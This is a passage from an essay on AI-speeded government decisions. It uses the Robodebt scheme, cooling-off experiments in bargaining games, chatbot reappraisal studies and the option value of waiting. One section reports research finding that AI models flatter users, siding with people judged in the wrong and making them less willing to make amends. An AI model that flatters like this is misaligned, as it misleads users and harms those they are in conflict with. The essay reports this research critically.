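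The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, could have challenged the scheme in 2017 but found that it met legal requirements. Ministers cited this finding against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 during work on the Cabinet proposal.

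Five years passed between the first written warnings and the end of averaging. The government then had to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.75 billion of debts. Slow execution gives people time to object, but officials can ignore their objections the whole time.

The main legal objection hardly changed over those years. Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, and the outside solicitors concluded in 2018 that it was not. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, took much the same view in September 2019. The department sought that last opinion only after Masterton had sued and its own lawyers had warned that averaging could not show she owed anything. Officials gave way when a court was likely to rule against them. A perfect prediction of the objections in 2014 would have repeated what they already had in writing.

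Masterton could sue because she had a debt. Once the department wiped it, the court had nothing to decide. According to a University of Sydney explainer (2023), the government "gamed" the case this way and nearly did the same with Amato's. A simulated claimant has no debt to dispute, so it cannot bring a case, however well it argues.

### What people find out when a plan reaches them

Some objections contain facts that nobody at the agency knows. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that central economic planners could never gather all the knowledge they would need. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamer is sailing half empty. Statistics omit these details because they lump together things that differ in ways that may matter to a decision. Hayek also thought that others could use such knowledge only with the active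 cooperation of the person who has it. A claimant may be the only person who knows that their landlord wants an excuse to evict them, and may not see why this matters until the letter arrives.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply that AI can turn much of this knowledge into data by learning from records, transcripts and the habits of skilled workers. A shopkeeper once knew the neighbourhood's tastes better than any distant executive, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn them from its sales data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI does worse in rare situations, though they expect this gap to shrink. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* objects that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. For example, Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and people wanted the Walkman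 only once they could buy one.

A perfect prediction would include all of this by definition, so the agency's loss here is a loss of information, and AI can already recover some of it. But recovering it can weaken the people who had it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a head office cannot profit from a café without the manager who knows the local customers, and the manager's share of the earnings reflects this. Once AI has recorded what the manager knows, the head office can own that knowledge too. Central ownership then produces more in total whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without the head office. If α is one half, central ownership produces more when λ is above 2.5.

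The model is about business investment, but caseworkers are in a similar position to the café manager. An agency that depends on caseworkers' knowledge has a practical reason to keep their support, and it loses that reason once AI has learned the same things.

### Objections with force behind them

Claimants can sue, staff can refuse to carry out an order, and a union can strike or bargain. Officials who foresee a strike may give way before it starts, so an accurate prediction can sometimes have the same effect as the strike. But this works only while people can still strike. If AI agents finish the job by evening, staff who refuse to open the files won't delay it. Claimants can still sue for their arrears, but not in time to keep their payments. The head might know exactly how everyone would have resisted and still have no reason to give way.

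Better information about people helps them only if the person who has it wants to help them or can be made to. The economist Acemoglu (2023) gives the extreme example of Stalin, who had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible while millions starved.

A prediction of how people will object can even be used against them. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that a simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government to design better services or to plan more effective deportations. With perfect predictions, the benefits agency could word its letter to produce the fewest appeals, or start with the claimants who would never complain. Robodebt's designers did a crude version of this without AI. After taking advice on "behavioural insights", they deliberately left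 the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Better predictions cannot restore the power that is missing here, but a law could, for instance by forbidding the agency to stop a payment while an appeal is pending.

### Predicted consent

Agreeing to something changes what others may do. If someone would gladly have lent a neighbour their car, the neighbour still has no right to take it without asking. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point in 1973 about theories that justify political principles by what people would agree to under fair conditions. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". It may still be evidence that the terms are fair. Likewise, a perfect prediction that claimants would accept a policy would be good evidence that the policy is fair.

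When a patient is unconscious, doctors rely on predicted consent and ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time. Doctors accept these errors because the patient cannot answer. They would not operate on a conscious adult without asking, even if a model could predict the answer perfectly.

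The benefits agency can consult its claimants, but it can stop a payment without their consent if it has legal authority and follows a fair procedure. So consent matters less to this order than it would to a surgical operation or an agreement to repay a debt by instalments.

A real "yes" can also fall short of consent. Some Robodebt recipients confirmed their employer's figure for the year online because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the system would average it and use the result to raise a debt against them.

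### Being heard

Research on *procedural justice* studies how fair people think a procedure is, apart from whether they like the result. In a field experiment on this published in 2010, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects either at meetings of representatives or by a direct vote of the villagers. The method had little effect on which projects the villages chose. But people in the villages that voted were much more satisfied, expected to benefit more from the projects and were more willing to contribute to them. An AI that predicted the villagers' choices perfectly could have picked the same projects without producing most of these effects.

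Voting gives people control as well as a hearing. In a 1990 laboratory study, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the two. They gave 179 students a task and set a goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

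A student's goal in a laboratory matters much less than a family's income, so the effect may differ in size when income is at stake. People who have a say and then get a bad result are also sometimes more resentful than people who had no say. Robert Folger and colleagues described this "frustration effect" in the 1970s.

If the agency told claimants that a model had already predicted what they would say, some might accept this as a kind of hearing, especially if the letter answered their particular worry. Many would probably find it insulting. Either way, a more accurate model would not turn the prediction into a conversation. This argument for hearings is also uncomfortable, because an agency could use them to make people accept a bad decision. The Robodebt recipients needed somebody to cancel their debts, and a sympathetic listener who left the debts in place would have helped them little.

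### Objections that other people can join

When someone complains in public, others may discover that they have the same problem. Robodebt notices did not explain how the system had calculated a debt, so recipients could easily assume the mistake was their own. In December 2016 and January 2017, many people told similar stories in newspapers and on social media. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, described the pattern in a letter to the minister, including the faulty averaging and the penalties on people the department might never have reached.

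Objections made in private had less effect. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department could therefore correct one person's debt and keep using the same method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important decisions made at that level and making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

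AI foresight could supply some of these public reasons. An agency could publish the objections its models predicted, along with its replies, and let anyone dispute them. If the report goes only to the agency's head, nobody else can support or contest the objections, even if the report is accurate. The remedy is to publish the report and give people enough time to read it, however good the model is.

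### Speaking for people without asking them

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulations of people in important policy decisions. One is that officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. Even a provisional result can become the baseline for later models once it enters the official record. Luo and colleagues would give such a simulation a significant role only if its developers had calibrated it with the group's participation, checked it against the group's own reports, and disclosed which differences between people it cannot capture.

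Another precondition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Its members should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, not only comment on finished results. They should also have a formal chance to dispute the results before anyone uses them in a recommendation.

The remaining precondition is accountability. The official record should name whoever commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. The commissioning body should not control the validation, and the people affected need a formal way to challenge how officials use the results.

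The benefits agency could do much of this in advance by building its simulation with claimants' groups before there was an order to test. But claimants could not dispute the results for this order in twenty minutes, so an agency that fully met the preconditions would have to restore some of the delay.

One of the requirements seems too strict. Luo and colleagues would count any disagreement between the model and the community's own reports as a failure of the model, but people also misjudge themselves. Claimants who sincerely expect to appeal may never do so, and records of past appeals could well be a better check on whether they will.

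Neuman makes a related argument in *Justice After Identity* (2026), a draft paper on language models and fairness. Neuman thinks that validated simulations could help officials anticipate objections and notice unequal burdens. But people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government that owes a community a consultation cannot provide it by using a model to predict what the community would say. Neuman calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". This objection would apply even if the model's predictions were perfect. It has most force where officials have a duty to consult, whereas a company wrongs nobody by simulating its customers' reactions to a new logo.

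### People who would not have objected anyway

All of this can make slow execution seem more democratic than it is. In the Robodebt pilots of 2015, only about 40 per cent of the people contacted got in touch with the department. Some of the others had moved, did not understand the letter, or thought their dealings with the benefits office were long over. Those who responded might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. One client quoted in Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* had a job when the debt arrived and felt privileged compared with people still on benefits, who were "powerless to do anything about it".

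Other people cannot object at all. Future generations will live with a decision about nuclear waste or public debt, and people abroad may suffer from a change in trade policy without having a vote or a right to sue. These people would lose no chance to object if a model replaced the eleven-week wait. The case for AI foresight is strong for them, because a model could at least describe their interests to the decision-maker.

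Future people cannot correct the model's account of what they want, but they cannot correct a human advocate's account either. Governments can also give such advocacy some influence. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but has no veto. Similarly, an agency could require its head to respond in writing to the model's case for absent people before any agents start work.

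The argument is weaker for people who could speak but are too poor, ill or busy. Predicting what they would say can become an excuse for not asking them. AI could instead make objecting easier by explaining the letter or helping to draft an appeal. *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) tested a tool of this general kind with 200 people, who learned about a proposed street redesign and then discussed it with two AI personas. One persona answered factual questions and the other encouraged reflection. Participants who had learned about the project from an immersive video remembered more than those who had read a web page, and they mentioned who would benefit more often when talking to the AI. The experiment used a fictional city, so it cannot show whether such help would bring more poor or busy people into a real consultation.

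Predictions could still help the benefits agency decide whom to contact. A model might pick out claimants who probably have a serious objection but probably won't raise it, such as someone with young children who has never answered a letter. A caseworker could then phone them before the agents stop their payments.

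## Calming down before deciding

Even a well-founded objection may achieve little if the head of the benefits agency is too angry to consider it. The anger would probably have faded over eleven weeks, but the agents finish by evening, when the head may still be angry.

A pause can calm an angry person in several ways. Physical arousal, such as a racing heart, fades if nothing renews it. Other business can distract the person from the insult. They may also calm down by reinterpreting the situation, which psychologists call *reappraisal*, for instance by noticing that the newspaper described a few dozen fraudsters but the order affects 40,000 other people. Only the fading of arousal plainly needs time. A phone call can distract someone at once, and a single sentence can change how they see a situation, so AI might be able to do either within minutes.

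### Ten minutes or a day

Many experiments on anger and delay use the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. They each receive the proposed amount if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people usually reject very low ones. Like the head's order, a rejection lets an angry person punish someone while also losing something themselves.

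In *Let me sleep on it* (2011), Grimm and Mengel found that responders accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers when they answered at once, but 60 to 80 per cent when they answered about ten minutes later. Their 2010 working paper explains that a questionnaire filled the ten minutes. They had 168 students play in pairs for €10, with half of the responders answering the offer before the questionnaire and half afterwards. Some questionnaires asked about things like favourite colours, some set puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and others asked for opinions on social justice, but which one people received made no detectable difference. With the delay, acceptance of €1 offers rose from zero to 66 per cent, and of €2 offers from 16 to 75 per cent.

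This is a very large effect for a ten-minute wait, but the sample was small. Each condition had 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of emotions fading over time from the effect of distraction, because everyone who waited was filling in a questionnaire. If distraction caused most of the effect, the head might benefit as much from ten minutes of unrelated paperwork.

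A whole day had much less effect in a larger experiment, which Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) describe in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*. They recruited 1,250 people online and let proposers offer either an equal split of ten units or a split that left the responder with only two. Some pairs played for cash, at €1 a unit. Others played for tickets in a lottery with six prizes of €500. A ticket was also worth €1 on average, but people often prefer a small chance of a large prize to its average value in cash, so the tickets stood in for higher stakes. Responders made a decision and then, 24 hours later, received an email that let them change it. These are the results for those who were offered two units:

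| | Lottery tickets | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responders | 112 | 94 |
| Rejected the offer at first | 27.7% | 42.6% |
| Rejected it a day later | 20.5% | 39.4% |
| Switched from rejecting to accepting | 11 | 9 |
| Switched from accepting to rejecting | 3 | 6 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes are high enough, but the evidence for this is thin. Rejections fell by about 7 percentage points with lottery tickets and 3 with cash, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two groups this small. The fall in the lottery group is significant when tested only for a fall (p = 0.029), but testing for a change in either direction would give about 0.057. It is clearer that most people kept their first answer. Of the 71 who initially rejected the offer, 20 accepted it a day later.

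Ten minutes seemed to do more than a day, perhaps because Grimm and Mengel's responders waited before answering, whereas the online responders had to reverse a decision they had already made. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to do this. The head of the agency would also have to reverse a decision, because the execution delay comes after the order. A short pause before signing might therefore calm the head of the agency more reliably than the eleven weeks did.

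The anger also had not gone away after a day. Responders with the unfair offer still felt angrier than those with the equal split when they made their final decision, and they reported similar emotions whether they played for tickets or cash. Of the 11 people in the lottery group who switched to accepting, nine said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. Another player admitted to first rejecting the offer to get back at the proposer. Some of these people may have changed their minds by thinking about what they wanted, without fully calming down.

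### What people do while they wait

Waiting can also make anger worse. *Retribution and emotional regulation* (2011), by Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues, reports five experiments in which delays generally reduced punishment by reducing negative emotion, but the effect depended on what people did while they waited. A delay led people with a distracting task to punish less and people who dwelt on their feelings to punish more. It made no difference to those who reappraised the situation.

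*The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* (Fabiansson and Denson, 2012) reports one of these experiments. Students received an unfair offer, then wrote about a trip to the grocery store, their thoughts, or their feelings for either 30 seconds or two and a half minutes. After 30 seconds, the three groups punished about equally. After two and a half minutes, those who wrote about their feelings punished more than the others. So the head might spend weeks rereading the exposé and end up angrier, and an AI that asked them to describe their fury could have the same effect in a few minutes.

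Fabiansson and Denson tested reappraisal with a stronger provocation. Students gave a short speech about subjects such as their life goals, then read a message, supposedly from another student, calling the speech boring and a waste of time. In the first experiment, 72 per cent of the insulted students gave up money to make sure this person got none, compared with 36 per cent of those who had received neutral feedback.

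In the second experiment, all the students received the insult and then wrote for 20 minutes. One group was distracted by writing about neutral subjects, such as the layout of a supermarket. The other reappraised the speech task by writing about it from an outsider's point of view and listing things they had learned from it. The distracted students' anger returned when they had to bargain with the person who had insulted them. The students who reappraised stayed calmer and made somewhat more generous offers, averaging $3.90 out of $10 instead of $3.41. But they did not accept significantly more of the offers they received, so feeling less angry did not stop them from rejecting offers as punishment.

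Other researchers have had more success in changing decisions. In *Reappraising the Ultimatum* (2013), Grecucci, Giorgetta and colleagues scanned people's brains while they reinterpreted offers to feel less or more emotion, and found that this strongly affected their decisions. According to *Emotion Regulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, learning to reappraise made the participants less likely to reject unfair offers. The paper's examples of reappraisal include thinking that it is only a game or that the other person may have made a mistake. The review *The Influence of Emotion on Fairness-Related Decision Making* notes that some responders reappraise without instruction and then accept more unfair offers.

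Reappraisal can therefore calm people within 20 minutes and sometimes changes what they do. Before the insult, Fabiansson and Denson warned the reappraisal group that their partner seemed to be in a bad mood, because reappraisal should work best before anger has fully developed. They note that reappraisal may take much more effort later. This may be a problem for the agency, because its head has already read the newspaper and lost their temper by the time an AI sees the order.

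### Is the calmer choice better?

Even a calm responder might reject an offer of €1, because they may reasonably think that punishing a greedy proposer is worth more than €1. People seldom reject unfair offers when the proposer would keep their share anyway, which suggests that many rejections are deliberate punishments rather than outbursts.

Grimm and Mengel's figures also show that proposers who make low offers benefit when responders calm down. When responders answered at once, a proposer who offered €1 got nothing, and an equal split was the most profitable offer. With the delay, a proposer who offers €1 keeps €9 about two times in three, or roughly €6 on average, which is more than the €5 from an equal split. A responder who always cools off before answering therefore makes it more profitable to offer €1 than to split equally. Fabiansson and Denson point out that someone with a reputation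 for getting angry may receive fairer offers.

Organisations can use delay against people. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often announce bad news on a Friday afternoon, so that nobody can react until Monday. The benefits agency could time its letters the same way, and a drop in complaints would not mean the claimants had decided the order was fair. Grimm and Mengel leave open whether the immediate or the delayed decision reveals what people really want.

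Calm is more valuable to the head than to a responder in the game. The responder punishes the person who made the offer, whereas the head is angry at the fraudsters in the newspaper but is stopping the payments of people whom a crude rule has flagged. Anger makes this mismatch easier to overlook, since it tends to make people feel certain and rely on mental shortcuts, according to the research that Fabiansson and Denson review. If calmer, the head might still want to punish fraud severely, but would be more likely to ask who is on the list.

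### Twenty minutes with a chatbot

A chatbot can lead someone through reappraisal at any hour, and two studies from 2026 suggest that this can help. The better evidence comes from *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* by Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), a randomised trial with 254 adults. Some had one conversation of about 20 minutes with a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chatbot asked about the break-up, looked for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", questioned the evidence for it and helped the person consider alternatives. The control group only answered surveys.

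After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the control group. These average improvements differed by 0.7 standard deviations (*d* = 0.70), which is fairly large for one conversation. About a month after the session, the improvements were 9.8 and 7.3 points (*d* = 0.26), so the control group had improved about three-quarters as much as the chatbot group.

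This pattern comes close to supporting the substitution claim, because the chatbot seems mostly to have sped up an improvement that would otherwise have taken weeks. But it is unclear why the control group improved so much in a month, when the average break-up had happened almost 18 months earlier. Answering questions about the break-up may have helped. About a third of the participants did not complete the one-week survey. The researchers also did not measure distress again for a week, so the trial cannot show that the chatbot would have calmed anyone by the same evening.

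*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) measured the immediate effect on stress but had no control group. In the study, 100 employees of a large US technology company discussed a stressful situation at work with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot asked 11 main questions, starting with what had happened and which thought was the most troubling, and ending with how the person might see the situation as a challenge or an opportunity. After an average of 23 minutes, stress had fallen from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale.

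The study's effect size was a rank-biserial correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean that everyone whose rating changed had become less stressed and 0 would mean that increases and decreases balanced out. Decreases in stress therefore clearly outweighed increases, though the average improvement was small. The study had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from reappraisal and how much from spending 23 minutes writing about the problem. Several participants compared the experience to keeping a journal.

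These studies measured distress and stress rather than anger, and neither asked people to make a decision afterwards. Fabiansson and Denson's participants became calmer but kept rejecting unfair offers, so an agency head who felt better after talking to a chatbot might still not withdraw the order. The participants in these studies had also agreed to discuss something that was bothering them, whereas the agency head may not be bothered by the order.

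### When the AI takes the angry person's side

An ordinary chatbot may do the opposite of reappraisal. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

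Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns. Compared with the more critical replies, flattery made people 28, 21 and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to resolve the conflict, and 62, 43 and 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, respectively. The effects were smallest in the real conflicts, which are closest to the head's situation.

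The experiments compared two kinds of AI advice but had no group that received none, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people more willing to apologise. They also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The models in the survey are now old, so newer ones might flatter less. But the experiments show that the kind of AI the head consults can matter as much as whether they consult one.

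People could not easily protect themselves, because they trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence, and the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. In an exploratory analysis in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view, which suggests one way that flattery works. A flattering AI might tell the head that firm action against fraud is understandable and long overdue, without mentioning the claimants.

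An angry person may also prefer this sort of reply. For *Moodie* (2026), Tsai, Cherng and Liao surveyed 15 people with a fear of missing out. One wanted emotional support when overwhelmed and found practical suggestions more useful once calmer. An AI that adapted to this preference would comfort the head on the morning of the exposé and save its criticism for later, when the agents had already stopped the payments.

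Developers can build in a check against this. Menzel and colleagues expected a single model to slip into agreeing with its users, so their system used one request to the model to write each reply and another to check whether the conversation had challenged the person's belief. The agency could use a similar check to make sure its AI had raised the case against the order. But users like flattery, which gives companies that sell chatbots a commercial reason to provide it.

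### A guardian angel that suggests waiting

An AI could also help without trying to calm anyone, by warning people when they are about to do something they may regret. Forethought has sketched a "guardian angel" that would do this while running alongside someone's email, documents and other everyday tools. It would look for signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness, hurry or strong emotion. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, it might do nothing, show a subtle cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. If the user had agreed beforehand, it could also alert someone they trust.

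Forethought suggests starting with a simple guard for heated emails. When someone writes an angry message, the guard could offer to reword it, bring in a colleague or schedule a review after a cooling-off period. At the benefits agency, the guard might detect that the head had written the order within an hour of reading the article, in much harsher language than usual, and suggest looking at it again the next morning.

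In that case the AI would recommend a delay rather than replace one. The delay could be much shorter than eleven weeks. Under the old arrangement, fraudsters on the list kept their payments for about five and a half weeks on average while staff worked through the files. Holding the order overnight would give them one more day of payments. Anger can outlast a night, as it did in the online experiment, so the hold might need to last a few days, but that would still be much shorter than five and a half weeks.

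The guardian angel would have to be accurate, because people will switch off a tool that keeps interrupting them. Suppose the head gives 1,000 orders a year, 20 of them in anger, and the tool flags 90 per cent of the angry orders and 5 per cent of the rest. It would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters would be false. The head might be used to ignoring them by the time the exposé appeared. Forethought acknowledges that such a tool would need to be very reliable before people would tolerate it.

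The head might also never install a guardian angel. Forethought worries that the people who would gain most from AI that helps them reflect, particularly decision-makers in governments and AI labs, may be the least likely to use it. Someone who feels certain has little reason to ask for help, and people are generally poor at predicting how they will feel once they are calm. A guardian angel would therefore work best if the head agreed to it while calm and could not dismiss its advice with one click when upset.

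### Anger at a real wrong

Not all anger needs calming. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it does the angry person no good. The people who complained publicly about Robodebt in December 2016 had good reason to be furious, and the Ombudsman began investigating the scheme the following month. If the department had offered them a chatbot to calm them down, fewer might have complained, but the debts would still have been false.

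Reappraisal can go wrong in this way because a comforting interpretation may be false. One question in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study was whether the original event justified such intense thoughts and feelings. Many Robodebt recipients would have been right to answer yes. One employee in the study complained that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and willing to cooperate, when the other team had already shown it was not.

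The head of the benefits agency may also be right to be angry, if people have stolen from a fund for families in need. An AI does not have to talk the head out of that anger. It could point out that many people on the list have done nothing wrong and are simply paid every four weeks. The head would still be as angry with the fraudsters, but would have much less reason to punish everyone else.

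## Evidence that only arrives with time

Suppose the head of the benefits agency has calmed down and wants to know who is on the list. AI could answer part of that question within the hour. The double-pay error follows from the rule and the payroll records, so anyone can find it by thinking hard enough about them. But nobody can work out in April, however hard they think, whether a landlord will evict a claimant in May.

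*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between logical and empirical uncertainty, using the example of a computer whose program somebody knows but whose output they can't predict. The program might calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. That uncertainty is logical, and thinking for longer will resolve it. If the output instead depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, the uncertainty is empirical, and someone has to look at the coin. The paper notes that most practical problems involve both.

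AI can reduce logical uncertainty quickly, because that takes more reasoning but no new observations. It could find the double-pay error this way if someone gave it the records.

Empirical uncertainty is harder to remove quickly. Some facts already exist but nobody at the agency knows them, such as why an employer paid a claimant twice the usual amount in March, and AI can help collect these. Others depend on events that have not happened yet, such as the eviction in May.

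### Why a forecast cannot contain tomorrow's news

An AI forecaster can still estimate how likely each answer is. Suppose it has found the double-pay error, and the agency has taken the affected people off the list. The agency's head still does not know whether the remaining mismatches are mostly fraud or mostly something harmless, such as back pay or employers' typing mistakes. The AI estimates a 70 per cent chance that they are mostly fraud, in which case the order is sound.

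Suppose a forecaster gives each of 700 orders like this one a 70 per cent chance of being sound. If the forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, 490 of the orders will be sound. The next day, news arrives about each order, and the forecaster raises the probability to 90 per cent for 500 of them and lowers it to 20 per cent for the other 200. If these new figures are also calibrated, 450 orders in the first group and 40 in the second will be sound, which again makes 490. The news helps the forecaster tell which orders are more likely to be sound, but it doesn't change how many are, so the new probabilities must still average 70 per cent.

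A calibrated forecaster's probability today therefore equals the probability it expects, on average, to give tomorrow. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. If the forecaster expects tomorrow's figure to average 80 per cent, its forecast should already be 80 per cent. Today's forecast reflects everything the forecaster can work out about future news, but the forecaster doesn't yet know which news will arrive.

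*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows how much a forecaster should expect to revise its forecast. The sum of the squared changes in its probability, counted until the truth is known, must on average equal *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For example, the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses is 25 per cent. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and stays there. If the first is heads, it rises to 50 per cent, then goes to zero or 100 per cent on the second toss. The sum of the squared changes averages 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

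For a 70 per cent forecast, the total is 0.21. A forecaster who gives 70 per cent and expects to stay close to it either won't learn the truth or isn't calibrated. Real forecasters make the opposite mistake and move too much. Augenblick and Rabin looked at more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20 per cent more movement than there should have been.

*Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) points out that the likely direction of a change in a forecast can be predictable even when the average change is zero. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will block the order in the next ten weeks, spread evenly over the weeks. After one week, the forecast has a 1 per cent chance of having jumped to 100 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of having slipped to about 9.1 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but the forecast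 will almost certainly go down. A head who watched it fall every week might wrongly conclude that the AI was slow to learn.

### Choosing before or after the news

In the 1970s, economists worked out how this kind of doubt should affect irreversible decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about the development of natural areas. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) is about whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests.

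Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. In the first, the owner of some land can develop it or leave it alone. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the land is worth developed (*D*) and how much it is worth preserved (*P*). An owner who has waited can now pick whichever is higher. One who settled the question at the start could only pick whichever seemed higher on average. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen, the argument is that

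E[max(*D*, *P*)] ≥ max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

The left side is what the owner can expect from choosing after the news, and the right side is what they can expect from choosing before it. The left side can't be smaller, because an owner who has seen the news can always make the choice they would have made without it. The left side is larger whenever some possible news would change the choice.

This applies even to an owner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result. Henry proved that if planners replace uncertain quantities with their averages, they will make irreversible decisions too often. Fisher admits to having done this, along with generations of other cost-benefit analysts. An agency makes the same mistake if it asks an AI only whether a plan's expected value is above zero, even if the answer is accurate.

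### To act, wait or drop the plan

We can put the benefits order in the same form, using invented numbers in, say, hundreds of thousands of pounds. If the mismatches are mostly fraud, stopping the payments gains 100. If they are mostly harmless, stopping the payments loses 150 in hardship, appeals and compensation. The head could instead hold the order for three weeks while investigators check a sample of files, which costs 10, mainly in payments to fraudsters. We assume for now that the investigators will find out which is true.

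With a 70 per cent chance that the order is sound, acting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If the head waits, the agency will go ahead only if the investigators find fraud, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. The *value of waiting* is the expected gain from postponing the choice until more is known, minus the loss from the delay. Here it is 60 − 25 = 35.

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), a mathematical paper on this sort of problem, separates the effect of the delay from the effect of the learning by adding a third option, choosing now and acting later. If the head decided today to stop the payments in three weeks, whatever the investigators found, the order would be worth 25 − 10 = 15. So the delay by itself loses 10, and being able to choose after the investigators report gains 45.

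An AI forecast could arrive first. The table compares the head's options at each probability it might give.

| Chance that the order is sound | Act now | Wait | Drop the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (before the forecast) | 25 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 75 | 80 | 0 |
| 20% | −100 | 10 | 0 |
| 98% | 95 | 88 | 0 |
| 5% | −137.5 | −5 | 0 |

Suppose the AI's analysis will move the probability to either 90 or 20 per cent. This would remove almost half of the uncertainty, as Augenblick and Rabin measure it. But waiting is the best choice at both probabilities, so the head would wait either way. The forecast therefore adds nothing to the value of the plan, which is still 60.

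A sharper forecast might move the probability to 98 or 5 per cent. The head should act at once if it is 98 per cent and drop the plan if it is 5 per cent. The forecasts must average 70 per cent, so the AI will give the higher one about 70 per cent of the time. That makes the plan worth about 0.7 × 95, or 66, which is more than waiting could achieve and close to the 70 that the agency would get if it learned the truth immediately and for free.

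The points at which the best choice changes come from comparing the options at any probability *p*:

- acting now is worth 100*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 250*p* − 150
- waiting is worth 100*p* − 10
- dropping the plan is worth 0

Acting beats waiting when 250*p* − 150 is more than 100*p* − 10, which is true when *p* is above about 0.933. Waiting beats dropping the plan when *p* is above 0.10, so the head should wait when *p* is between 0.10 and about 0.933. Someone who forgot that waiting was possible would act whenever *p* was above 0.6.

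A forecast is therefore useful only if it might move the probability past one of these thresholds. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that have to decide whether to examine a plan that has gone off course. Examining the plan is worthwhile only if the findings could change what the agent does, and greater uncertainty does not always make the examination more valuable.

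This assumes that the head is willing to wait. If the head insists on deciding today, the forecast becomes very useful, because the agency can act if it is 90 per cent and drop the plan if it is 20. That raises the plan's value from 25 to about 54. The forecast is worth having, since it recovers more than four-fifths of what the agency loses by refusing to wait, but the plan is still worth about 6 less than it would be if the agency waited.

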